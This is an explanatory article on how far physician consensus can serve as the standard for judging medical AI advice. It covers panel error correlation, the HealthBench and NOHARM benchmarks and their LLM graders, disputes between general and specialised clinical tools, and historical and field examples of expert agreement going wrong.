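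The assumption that physicians err independently is doubtful, because they read the same textbooks and everyone on a panel sees the same written case with the same facts missing. Suppose that every physician gets the same 10% of cases wrong, and that each is still right 80% of the time overall. Each must then get 88.9% of the remaining cases right. If their errors on those cases are independent, a majority of three gets 96.6% of them right, which is 86.9% of all cases.

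| Panel | Errors independent | 10% of cases mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very large panel | Close to 100% | Close to 90% |

No panel can exceed 90%, however many physicians join it. Going from three members to five adds about two percentage points, and adding more gains almost nothing.

Shared errors also make the panel look more accurate than it is. Two of these physicians agree on 68% of cases when their errors are independent and on 82% with the misleading cases, although neither has become more accurate. A unanimous panel of three is wrong about 1.5% of the time when errors are independent, but about 14% of the time with the misleading cases. Researchers cannot tell these situations apart using only the ratings. They need outside evidence, such as a later test result or the patient's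 outcome.

### Studies of pooled diagnoses

In diagnosis, researchers can check whether a group's answer is right by choosing cases with a known diagnosis. Barnett and colleagues used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students practise. Each user ranked possible diagnoses without meeting the others in the group. The researchers then combined the lists by adding up weighted rankings, with the most weight on each user's first choice. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases, groups of two in about 75% and groups of nine in 85.6%. Pairs of doctors from outside the relevant specialty were correct in 77.7% of cases, compared with 66.3% for individual specialists in their own field.

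Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, found a flaw in that comparison. Barnett and colleagues had merged different names for the correct diagnosis but not different names for the same wrong one, so only votes for wrong diagnoses could be split between names. Kurvers and colleagues automatically matched all the diagnoses to a standard medical vocabulary and reanalysed 1,333 of the cases. Accuracy was lower overall, but it still rose from 46% for one person to 76% for ten, so the benefit of pooling does not depend on the flaw.

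Pooling helped even people who were right less than half the time. This is possible when there are many diagnoses to choose from, because the wrong answers can be spread across a dozen diseases while the right answers are all the same. A panel that marks AI advice "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't have this advantage, because every wrong vote goes to the same label.

Physicians sometimes agree on a wrong diagnosis. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) pooled the diagnoses of British general practitioners (GPs) in simulated groups of three to nine. A group's most common diagnosis was right more often than the average GP in eight of nine written cases. When GPs interviewed actors playing patients, without software to suggest diagnoses, pooling made the result worse in 5 of 12 cases. Individual GPs were right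 63% of the time on the written cases and 48% with the actors. Pooling tended to fail on the hardest cases, where many GPs gave the same wrong diagnosis.

A panel's best member is hard to identify, which makes it difficult to improve decisions by following that person. Blanchard and colleagues found that following the most confident GP helped only slightly, and following the most experienced one lowered accuracy. A track record is more useful than confidence or experience for choosing whom to follow. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spine images, found that pooled readings were more accurate than the best reader's when the readers were about equally good, but less accurate when their abilities differed too much.

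## How is physician consensus used to test AI advice?

AI companies release new models every few months, too often for anyone to assemble a new panel of physicians to judge each one. Researchers therefore have physicians write rubrics once and then apply the same rubrics to every model. A fixed set of cases with a scoring method is called a *benchmark*. Two such benchmarks are prominent in medicine. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made HealthBench, and Wu and colleagues made NOHARM, which uses the expert ratings described earlier.

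### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with patients and some with clinicians, and the model being tested answers the last message in each. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries points, positive for things a good answer should contain and negative for things it should avoid.

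Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, works through an illustrative case. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin. She is scared of needles, worries about low blood sugar and asks what she should know. The rubric looks like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
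| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a clinician about the dose | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

Another LLM, the grader, reads the conversation and the answer and decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total points earned divided by the 22 positive points available. The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one, so it scores 100%. Without the remark that modern needles are very fine, it would earn 16 points, or 73%. If it also made something up, it would drop to 8 points, or 36%.

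An answer that met every positive criterion but contained made-up information would still score 64%. An answer that contained nothing made up but omitted safety monitoring would score about the same (68%), though a doctor would probably treat the two very differently. The benchmark's overall score averages all the conversations, so it cannot show which kind of failure lowered a model's score.

Most of these criteria express the views of the few physicians who worked on each conversation. OpenAI also offers a narrower version with 34 criteria, selected because physicians strongly agreed on them, that apply to 3,671 of the conversations. This version is closer to a consensus, but 34 general criteria can't cover the details of a particular patient's treatment.

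Agreement among physicians also doesn't guarantee that a criterion matches the medical evidence. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't formally link its criteria to guidelines or trials and gives no rationale for its points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes one remedy. Physicians wrote 1,536 test items in Chinese, and the researchers tied each medical claim in the scoring criteria to a passage in a dated source. Ten LLMs scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios from real laboratory cases. In those scenarios, they averaged 0.770 on picking out the relevant facts about the patient but only 0.160 on turning them into recommendations.

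### HealthBench Professional and current scores

HealthBench no longer separates the leading models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models on it and dropped it from its index because the scores were so close together. The index kept HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026. That benchmark has 525 conversations between a clinician and a model, and its scoring adjusts for answer length.

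OpenAI deliberately made this version hard. About a third of the cases come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean 40% of the advice clinicians ordinarily get is wrong. At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8.

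By November 2026 newer models had moved ahead. *InclusionMed* gives their scores by type of task, and some of the types overlap:

| Type of task | Median of ten leading models | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Assessment and diagnosis | 59.1 | 67.7 | 62.9 | 59.4 |
| Treatment planning | 53.0 | 63.3 | 58.4 | 53.8 |
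| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 |

All ten models did worse on treatment planning than on diagnosis, but clinicians send OpenEvidence more than twice as many questions about treatment as about diagnosis.

Physicians who answered the same cases for OpenAI, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. On the original HealthBench, physicians without AI scored 13%. A low score can mean that an answer is either wrong or short, so these results probably don't show that doctors fail at medicine by doctors' own standards. In the original benchmark, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, and a busy physician who writes three correct sentences will miss many of them.

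### How NOHARM's panel built its rubrics

HealthBench covers everything from emergencies to paperwork. NOHARM is narrower, and its score depends on how much harm a patient could suffer if a clinician simply followed the advice. The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question and the specialist replies from the chart without seeing the patient. Wu and colleagues built the benchmark in five steps:

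1. Three physicians sampled from a database of 4,356 consultations and picked 149 that had enough detail and clinical importance. They covered ten specialties, from allergy to pulmonology.
2. After the physicians had disguised the patients' details, specialists from different institutions reviewed each case along with the recommendations, and made minor changes or added missing facts in 61% of cases. A case went forward only if every reviewer approved it. The final set has ten cases per specialty, or 100 in all.
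3. Eight LLMs proposed both good and bad actions for each case, 17,278 in total. A physician merged the duplicates, with help from LLMs, which left 4,249 options.
4. Three physicians rated each option independently, which made 12,747 ratings from a panel of 29.
5. The researchers turned the ratings into grades of harm.

The panel used the nine-point scale of the RAND/UCLA method, with harm definitions from the World Health Organization:

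| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Leaving the action out could cause severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) harm |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain, with no grade of harm |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Taking the action could cause mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters graded it severe. If two thought that skipping a blood test could be catastrophic and one thought the harm would be moderate, the omission counts as moderate. This rule keeps one alarmed physician from inflating the severe-harm rate, but it also means that a danger only one specialist recognised doesn't count as severe.

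For options the physicians considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. That is high agreement, but the range is wide enough that ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they run from mild to severe harm. The figure also excludes the uncertain options, where physicians are more likely to differ.

Because LLMs generated the options, the rubric may be missing an action that none of the eight models included, and no tool would then lose credit for leaving it out.

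### The severity-weighted score

NOHARM's main score combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of a tool's recommendations that the panel considered appropriate, and it falls when the tool makes errors of commission. *Recall* is the share of the appropriate actions that the tool recommended, and it falls with errors of omission. Both give more weight to actions with more at stake. An action counts 1 if the possible harm is mild, 8 if it is moderate and 24 if it is severe, while uncertain actions count one-third. A partly correct recommendation gets half credit. The two measures then combine into a single number, called F1:

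F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Omitting one of them could cause severe harm, omitting either of two others moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining four mild harm. Their total weight is 24 + 2 × 8 + 4 × 1 = 44. A tool recommends the most important action, one of the moderate ones and two of the mild ones, for a weight of 34. It also recommends a drug that could do moderate harm, which has a weight of 8. Then

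- precision = 34 ÷ (34 + 8) = 81%
- recall = 34 ÷ 44 = 77%
- F1 = 79%.

If the same tool had left out only the most important action, its precision would have been 10 ÷ 18 = 56% and its recall 10 ÷ 44 = 23%. Its F1 would have been 32%, less than half its score with that action included.

Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose the ratio of 1 to 8 to 24 from a range in which the ranking of the models stayed stable. They did not derive it from patient data. Their method supports the ranking more than it supports any single score, because there is no medical basis for counting a severe error as exactly three times as bad as a moderate one.

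### What the models left out

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent or notable LLMs and four retrieval-based clinical tools. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. For comparison, they also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and its severe-harm rate was 37%.

An adviser that recommends nothing can only make errors of omission, so its severe error rate of 37% is the share of cases with at least one action that all three raters considered essential. In the other 63%, a tool could cause severe harm only by recommending something dangerous. Omissions made up more than 80% of all severe errors, so the weakest model, with a severe error rate of 24.6%, probably missed an essential action in about half the cases that had one. It did better than recommending nothing, but a physician who relied on it would often have had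 to supply the most important step herself.

Strict grading may account for part of the omission count, because the grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the colleague who asked for advice. These doubts matter less for the severe errors, because three physicians had to agree independently that leaving the action out could do severe harm.

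The researchers also tested whether irrelevant details made the models' advice worse. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, so a clinician who enters a patient's history in a different order or with more background may get worse advice about the same problem.

All these rates come from 100 selected consultations, most of them puzzling but not urgent. Wu and colleagues caution against reading them as the rate at which patients would be harmed.

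### Why an LLM does the grading

NOHARM has ten variants of each case, and scoring one system takes about 46,700 decisions on whether an answer contains a particular action. A physician who made one decision every ten seconds would need about 130 hours per system. Wu and colleagues used LLMs instead. Gemini 3 Flash lists the actions in an answer and matches them to the rubric, and Gemini 3.5 Flash corrects its mistakes.

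To check this grader, three physicians labelled 1,410 actions by hand. The grader agreed with them at an average kappa of 0.804, while the physicians agreed with one another at 0.784. The difference is too small to suggest that the grader is better than a physician, but it seems about as consistent. OpenAI justified HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, in the same way. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

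LLM graders have done less well in other tests. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) draws on 9,217 scores from 160 clinicians in seven studies, and reports that leading LLMs often disagreed with physicians and with each other when grading open-ended answers. Extra training on a small number of cases brought a grader up to physicians' level. NOHARM's grader probably did better because its task is easier. It only has to check whether, say, a blood test appears in the answer, because physicians have already decided whether the test is a good idea. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* fits this explanation. Its automated grader agreed closely with a majority of three physicians overall, but less closely on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly.

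Physicians agree less when the question is broader. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), three physicians judged whether AI answers to 40 real consultations matched what the specialist had written. All three agreed in only 61% of cases, and kappa between pairs ranged from 0.34 to 0.59. The best LLM grader had a kappa of 0.75 against their majority vote. The paper compares this with 0.69 to 0.90 for the physicians, but those figures are raised by counting each physician's own vote towards the majority. Against individual physicians, which is a fairer comparison, the LLM's kappa was 0.55 to 0.65, at least as good as the physicians' agreement with each other.

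### From agreement to correctness

A kappa of 0.804 is good evidence that NOHARM's grader matches answers to the rubric much as a physician would. It doesn't test whether the rubric lists what the patient needs, so it can't show that the advice is right. If the rubric for the urinary infection described earlier required a five-day course, a perfect grader and three physicians would all mark down the UK's three-day course, even though the advice was sound.

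Even as a measure of the grader alone, kappa doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes affect some tools more than others. Suppose a physician and an LLM each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The physician's mistakes come from tiredness and fall on all the tools about equally. The LLM's all come from failing to recognise actions that an answer implies but doesn't state. Both may have a similar kappa, but the LLM will consistently mark down whichever tool writes most briefly, and adding test cases won't correct that.

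It also matters which company made the grader, since an LLM might favour answers that resemble its own. GPT-5.4 graded the HealthBench Professional answers for *InclusionMed*, and GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, had the highest score of the three named models in every row of the table above. This may reflect the grader's bias, or GPT-6 Astra may be better. Wu and colleagues checked for this bias by switching to graders from Google and Anthropic, which still gave OpenAI's models the highest marks among general models.

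Switching graders can change the scores a lot. Inspect Evals reran three older models on 250 conversations from HealthBench's consensus version, with a smaller OpenAI model as the grader. The models failed 19% to 22% of the criteria, compared with 8% to 12% in OpenAI's own results. The sample was smaller and one of the models had since changed, but all three did worse, which suggests the grader caused the difference. Scores from research teams that use different graders are therefore hard to compare, even when the rubrics are the same.

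### The dispute over general and specialised tools

These details matter to hospitals, which can buy a specialised clinical tool or give their staff a general chatbot. Benchmarks have given conflicting results on which performs better.

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York health system. They tested two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini got 97.4% right and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER. The researchers also used 500 questions from HealthBench and 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone had sent to the hospital's own version of GPT. Physicians scored the answers to the clinicians' queries from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had written each one.

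| System | HealthBench questions | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

Google's free AI search summary scored 3.27 on the clinicians' queries, about the same as the two specialised tools.

The study did not originally include the clinicians' queries. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers and that another OpenAI model had ranked near the top. The exam questions and HealthBench were also public, so the general models might have been trained on them, and no physician had checked any of the answers.

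Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 private queries and 12 physician raters. They also replaced the single grader for HealthBench with a vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduced OpenAI's influence, but the new graders were the same three general models the study was testing, and neither specialised tool was included. The reviewer pointed out that the grading was still circular. The researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

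The physicians' ratings therefore deserve more weight. All 12 raters ranked the general models above the specialised tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. A measure of agreement similar to kappa was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of the scores were within a point of each other. Three physicians scored each answer, so the averages over 100 queries are more reliable than any one score.

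The researchers found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, so those averages do not show that the specialised tools were more dangerous. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84. If its overall score is a plain average of the four qualities that physicians rated (correctness, completeness, safety and clarity), it scored about 3.37 on the other three. Poor presentation therefore explains some of the gap. In their notes on its low-scoring answers, raters mentioned missing clinical content 15 times, disorganised writing 13 times and factual errors only 4 times. UpToDate had a different weakness, refusing to answer 19% of the queries.

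OpenEvidence and UpToDate both criticized the study. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract it, claiming that the researchers had wanted access to its software for a competing product and had published after the company refused. Oermann said that he and his colleagues stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate complained that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. That criticism has some merit, because the physicians scored the answers to the 100 queries on general qualities and had no list of what each answer should contain.

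### Why NOHARM ranks them the other way

On NOHARM, the four specialised tools had the lowest rates of severe harm, and as a group they beat the four best general models. This held whether or not the researchers prompted the models to be complete. In the benchmark's first version, which included AMBOSS LiSA and Glass Health, the specialised tools did not have the lowest rate of severe errors. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases for AMBOSS LiSA and 11.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general model.

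Prior exposure to the test cases is unlikely to explain the newer result. Wu and colleagues released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. A model they deliberately trained on the public cases did almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the tools they ranked showed such a gap.

The different standards could explain both rankings. NOHARM gives no credit for clarity, so a disorganised answer that contains every important action scores very well. The physicians in the NYU study gave clarity as much space on the form as correctness. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who worked on neither project, told Spichak that this kind of holistic rating favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

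Omissions are also easier to catch under NOHARM's standard than under NYU's. NOHARM's grader has a list of what each case requires and can mark every missing item, while the NYU raters had to notice for themselves that something was missing. Their notes show they caught some omissions, but a rater without a list is more likely to give a high mark to an answer that is clear and correct but incomplete. If most severe errors are omissions, as NOHARM's results suggest, then the NYU finding of no difference in harmful content may be weak evidence of which tools are safer.

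The two studies also differed in ways unrelated to the standard. The NYU researchers typed their questions into the specialised tools' websites but queried the general models through a programming interface. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both ways, and the scores were always lower when the questions were typed by hand, although the test dates differed too. The studies also used different products and different versions of the general models. Neither study scored citation quality, which is one of the main reasons clinicians give for choosing a retrieval-based tool.

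Companies advertise rankings that favour them. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) promotes the first place on NOHARM of Doximity, Mullie's employer. But first place among the four specialised tools means little, because Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe harm among them.

OpenEvidence replied with *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which physicians preferred its answers to those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians, as Spichak reports. The researchers checked whether the result depended on answer length or on whether a rater was a registered OpenEvidence user.

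The source of the questions may matter as much as the funding. This study used reworded questions from OpenEvidence's users along with some from HealthBench, while the NYU team used questions that clinicians had put to a GPT model. Clinicians don't choose which tool to ask at random. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre and co-wrote NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many others do the same, each study mostly tested the tools on the kinds of questions clinicians already thought the winner handled well.

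## How far can physician consensus be trusted as the standard?

A high score on HealthBench or NOHARM means that a tool's advice matches what a panel of physicians wanted to see. Those physicians may all be wrong about something, and when they disagree, the standard depends partly on whom the researchers happened to ask.

### How physicians split on AI answers

OpenAI had physicians mark a large sample of HealthBench answers to check its automated grader. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 yes-or-no judgments, in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a particular criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where each case is one answer judged on one criterion. They said yes 77% of the time, and random marking at that rate would have produced agreement on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore roughly 0.37.

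Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the sources of variation in the judgments. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation, and differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

Part of that remainder is harmless, because good answers should get different marks from bad ones. The rate at which pairs of physicians split over the same answer gives a rough estimate of the rest. For yes-or-no marks, the variance due to such disagreement is half that rate, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement over the same answer therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance, and very little of it comes from some physicians being stricter than others.

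Suppose an answer tells a man with chest pain to "get checked today", and two physicians must judge whether it meets the criterion of sending him to emergency care. One says it does and the other disagrees, but they may swap sides on the next answer, about a feverish baby. Replacing the strict graders would not fix this. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the worst criteria might not help much either, since the criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

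Some physicians may also grade the same case differently from one day to the next. No physician graded the same case twice, so how often this happens can't be measured from this data. In 94% of cases there were exactly two graders, so most splits were one against one, with no majority.

### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

Physicians had separately labelled many of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence was unsettled, and 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information that someone could have supplied.

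A likely reason is that physicians fill in missing information differently. If a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, one physician may picture a healthy adult and accept a simple yes. Another may think of kidney disease or pregnancy and want the AI to ask first. Both know the same medicine, and they would probably agree if they had one more fact about the woman. By contrast, when the evidence is unsettled, physicians often know this and can agree that the AI should say so.

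The low figure for unsettled medicine comes from physicians judging whether an answer met a criterion, which is easier than deciding whether a patient should have an operation. It doesn't mean that physicians agree on what to do when evidence is weak. The RAND panels described earlier, which did judge whether patients should have a procedure, agreed less about hysterectomy, where the evidence was weaker, than about heart procedures.

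Adding missing facts to test cases is still an easy improvement, and the specialists who reviewed NOHARM's cases did so for many of them. It will not remove most of the disagreement, because the uncertainty labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. It also makes test cases more complete than the questions clinicians type into a chatbot, which often lack the same facts.

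### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

Physicians disagree about patients as well as about AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. Pathologists who read the same atypia slide a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Agreement on major depression was also low in the DSM-5 field trials mentioned earlier.

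How much physicians agree also depends on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, they agreed with one another on 67% of scores for one set of diagnostic cases and 95% for a set of management cases. Agreeing with physicians "as well as they agree with each other" is therefore a much lower standard for an automated grader on the diagnostic cases than on the management cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the diagnostic standard with 68% agreement, which still left about a third of the scores in dispute.

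### When experts agreed on a dangerous treatment

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm. By the 1980s drug companies had several medicines, including encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the extra beats. Leefmann (2021) recounts in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* that doctors prescribed them widely because they believed, reasonably, that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

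The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats also kept people alive. It enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review. The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part early. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), as Journal Watch (1991) reported. This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

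An individual doctor would have struggled to see this. A cardiologist with 40 such patients on the drugs could expect about three deaths in ten months instead of one or two. There were warning signs, though. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) reported that 98% of its 65 survey respondents had patients whose rhythm problems got worse on antiarrhythmic drugs. A doctor can notice a worsening rhythm in one patient, but finding out whether the drugs cause more deaths than they prevent requires comparing death rates in similar groups with and without the drugs.

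Suppose researchers in 1988 had built a benchmark like NOHARM and included one of these patients. If all three raters believed that withholding an antiarrhythmic drug could lead to sudden death, the benchmark would have listed "start flecainide" as an essential action with the maximum weight. An AI that recommended the drug would have earned full credit, while one that advised against it because no trial had shown that it saved lives would have been marked as making a severe error of omission. The raters' perfect agreement would have made these scores look especially trustworthy.

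It is less clear whether a real panel would have been unanimous. Leefmann relies on an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who found considerable disagreement among the experts of the time. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies then organised a conference to decide what evidence the drugs needed for approval. Its chairman, the cardiologist Joel Morganroth, had support from the companies, invited mostly speakers who favoured their position and prevented critical discussion. The conference accepted suppression of extra beats as sufficient evidence and gave the impression that the experts agreed.

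If Holman is right, the experts' agreement partly resulted from who took part and who controlled the discussion. A mixed panel that rated in private, under the RAND/UCLA rule for disagreement, might have classed the drugs as uncertain, and would then have marked the cautious AI down only slightly. A panel picked from the conference speakers would have marked it down heavily.

The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* describes a 1992 *JAMA* analysis of expert advice on treating heart attacks. The researchers compared 30 years of recommendations in expert reviews and textbook chapters with what the experts could have learned by pooling the trials already available. The experts had failed to recognize that some treatments, such as drugs that dissolve clots, were effective and that others were dangerous.

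The consensus can also go wrong again after a trial corrects it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to patients the trial had not studied, including people with stable coronary disease or a thickened heart muscle. If that is correct, a panel today could mark an AI down for recommending flecainide to a patient who might benefit from it.

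### Three yardsticks in two Nigerian clinics

Researchers seldom apply several standards to the same advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did so in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Between January and May 2025, 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. For each patient, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback on it from an LLM and then revised it. The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, and for 95% they said the LLM had helped them provide better care.

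None of these plans was used to treat a patient. A physician at the clinic saw and treated each patient independently, then rated the health worker's two plans without being told which one was made with the LLM. Academic physicians from a local university and teaching hospital rated the plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes, with two reviewers per patient. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to eligible patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests.

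| Standard | Measure | Before the LLM | Change after the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Plan contains an error | 64.2% | −0.9 points (may be chance) |
| | Risk of long-term harm | 8.6% | −0.9 points (may be chance) |
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | Plan contains an error | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
| | Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Plan contains an error | 93.2% | −3.6 points (may be chance) |
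| | Risk of long-term harm | 47.1% | −6.5 points (may be chance) |
| Laboratory tests | Negative malaria tests ordered | 52.2% | −3.8 points |
| | Negative urinary tests ordered | 7.1% | +3.7 points |
| | Negative anaemia tests ordered | 8.2% | +5.1 points |
| | Cases missed, all three conditions | 0.3% to 10.0% | No significant change |

The LLM removed a quarter of the faulty plans as judged by the academic physicians, but had almost no benefit as judged by the physicians who saw the patients. Those who saw the patients found slightly fewer missing drugs and care instructions after the LLM's feedback, but also more tests that they considered useless. The laboratory results showed fewer wasted tests for malaria, more for the other two conditions and no clear gain in finding disease.

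The sample was only 59 patients, so some of the gap between the two groups of physicians could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues also chose these patients largely because the on-site physicians rated the original plans as very harmful or saw a large change after the feedback, which helps explain the 93.2%. Yet the two groups clearly judged the same plans differently. The on-site physician's agreement with each of the two academic reviewers on whether a plan risked short-term harm was barely better than chance (kappa 0.06 and 0.03). Agreement on long-term harm was higher, with a kappa of about 0.3.

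High blood pressure seems to account for much of the difference between the academic and on-site physicians. In a sample of the LLM's feedback, a patient with a painful leg joint had a reading of 163/107. The LLM advised rechecking and treating her blood pressure before prescribing naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it. A reviewer reading the note may think better care could prevent a stroke. The doctor who met the patient may judge that she came about her leg and is unlikely to keep taking blood pressure pills. Abaluck and colleagues could not determine which group was closer to the truth, since the academic physicians had more training but the on-site physicians had more information.

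Reviewers usually read the notes afterwards, as they had for the LLM tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, so they can't account for anything the original clinician missed or didn't write down. But the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard too. They had ordered a blood test for only four of the 49 patients whose results indicated anaemia. Scoring the LLM by how closely it followed the physician's plan would have penalised it for suggesting a blood test to any of the other 45.

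### When the AI knows something the panel doesn't

As AI systems improve, they will more often give correct answers that the panelists don't recognise and so can't credit. A majority vote makes this problem worse because it filters out knowledge that only a few physicians have, just as it filters out individual mistakes. If one physician in ten has read about a new treatment, a single randomly chosen rater would recognise it as the correct answer 10% of the time, but a majority of three would do so only 2.8% of the time.

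Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, use HealthBench to show that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. They took 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed on 3,380, and in the rest at least one clinician disagreed with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in every disputed case, its accuracy would be 66.2% and the clinicians' 87.6%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy would be 100% and theirs 78.5%. Both scenarios fit the same labels. They are extremes rather than estimates, and both assume that all three were right whenever they agreed.

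Kaul and Khurshid also give a medical example, in which a 28-year-old woman was hospitalized nine times in a year with inflammation of the pancreas. She had an unusual variant in one copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and wrote in a published case report that the attacks stopped. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question whose best answer was that ivacaftor is effective, with low certainty. They then had Gemini check the answers against the drug's official label, a method that other researchers have used to build benchmarks. Gemini approved "ineffective" as the correct answer because the label doesn't cover such patients.

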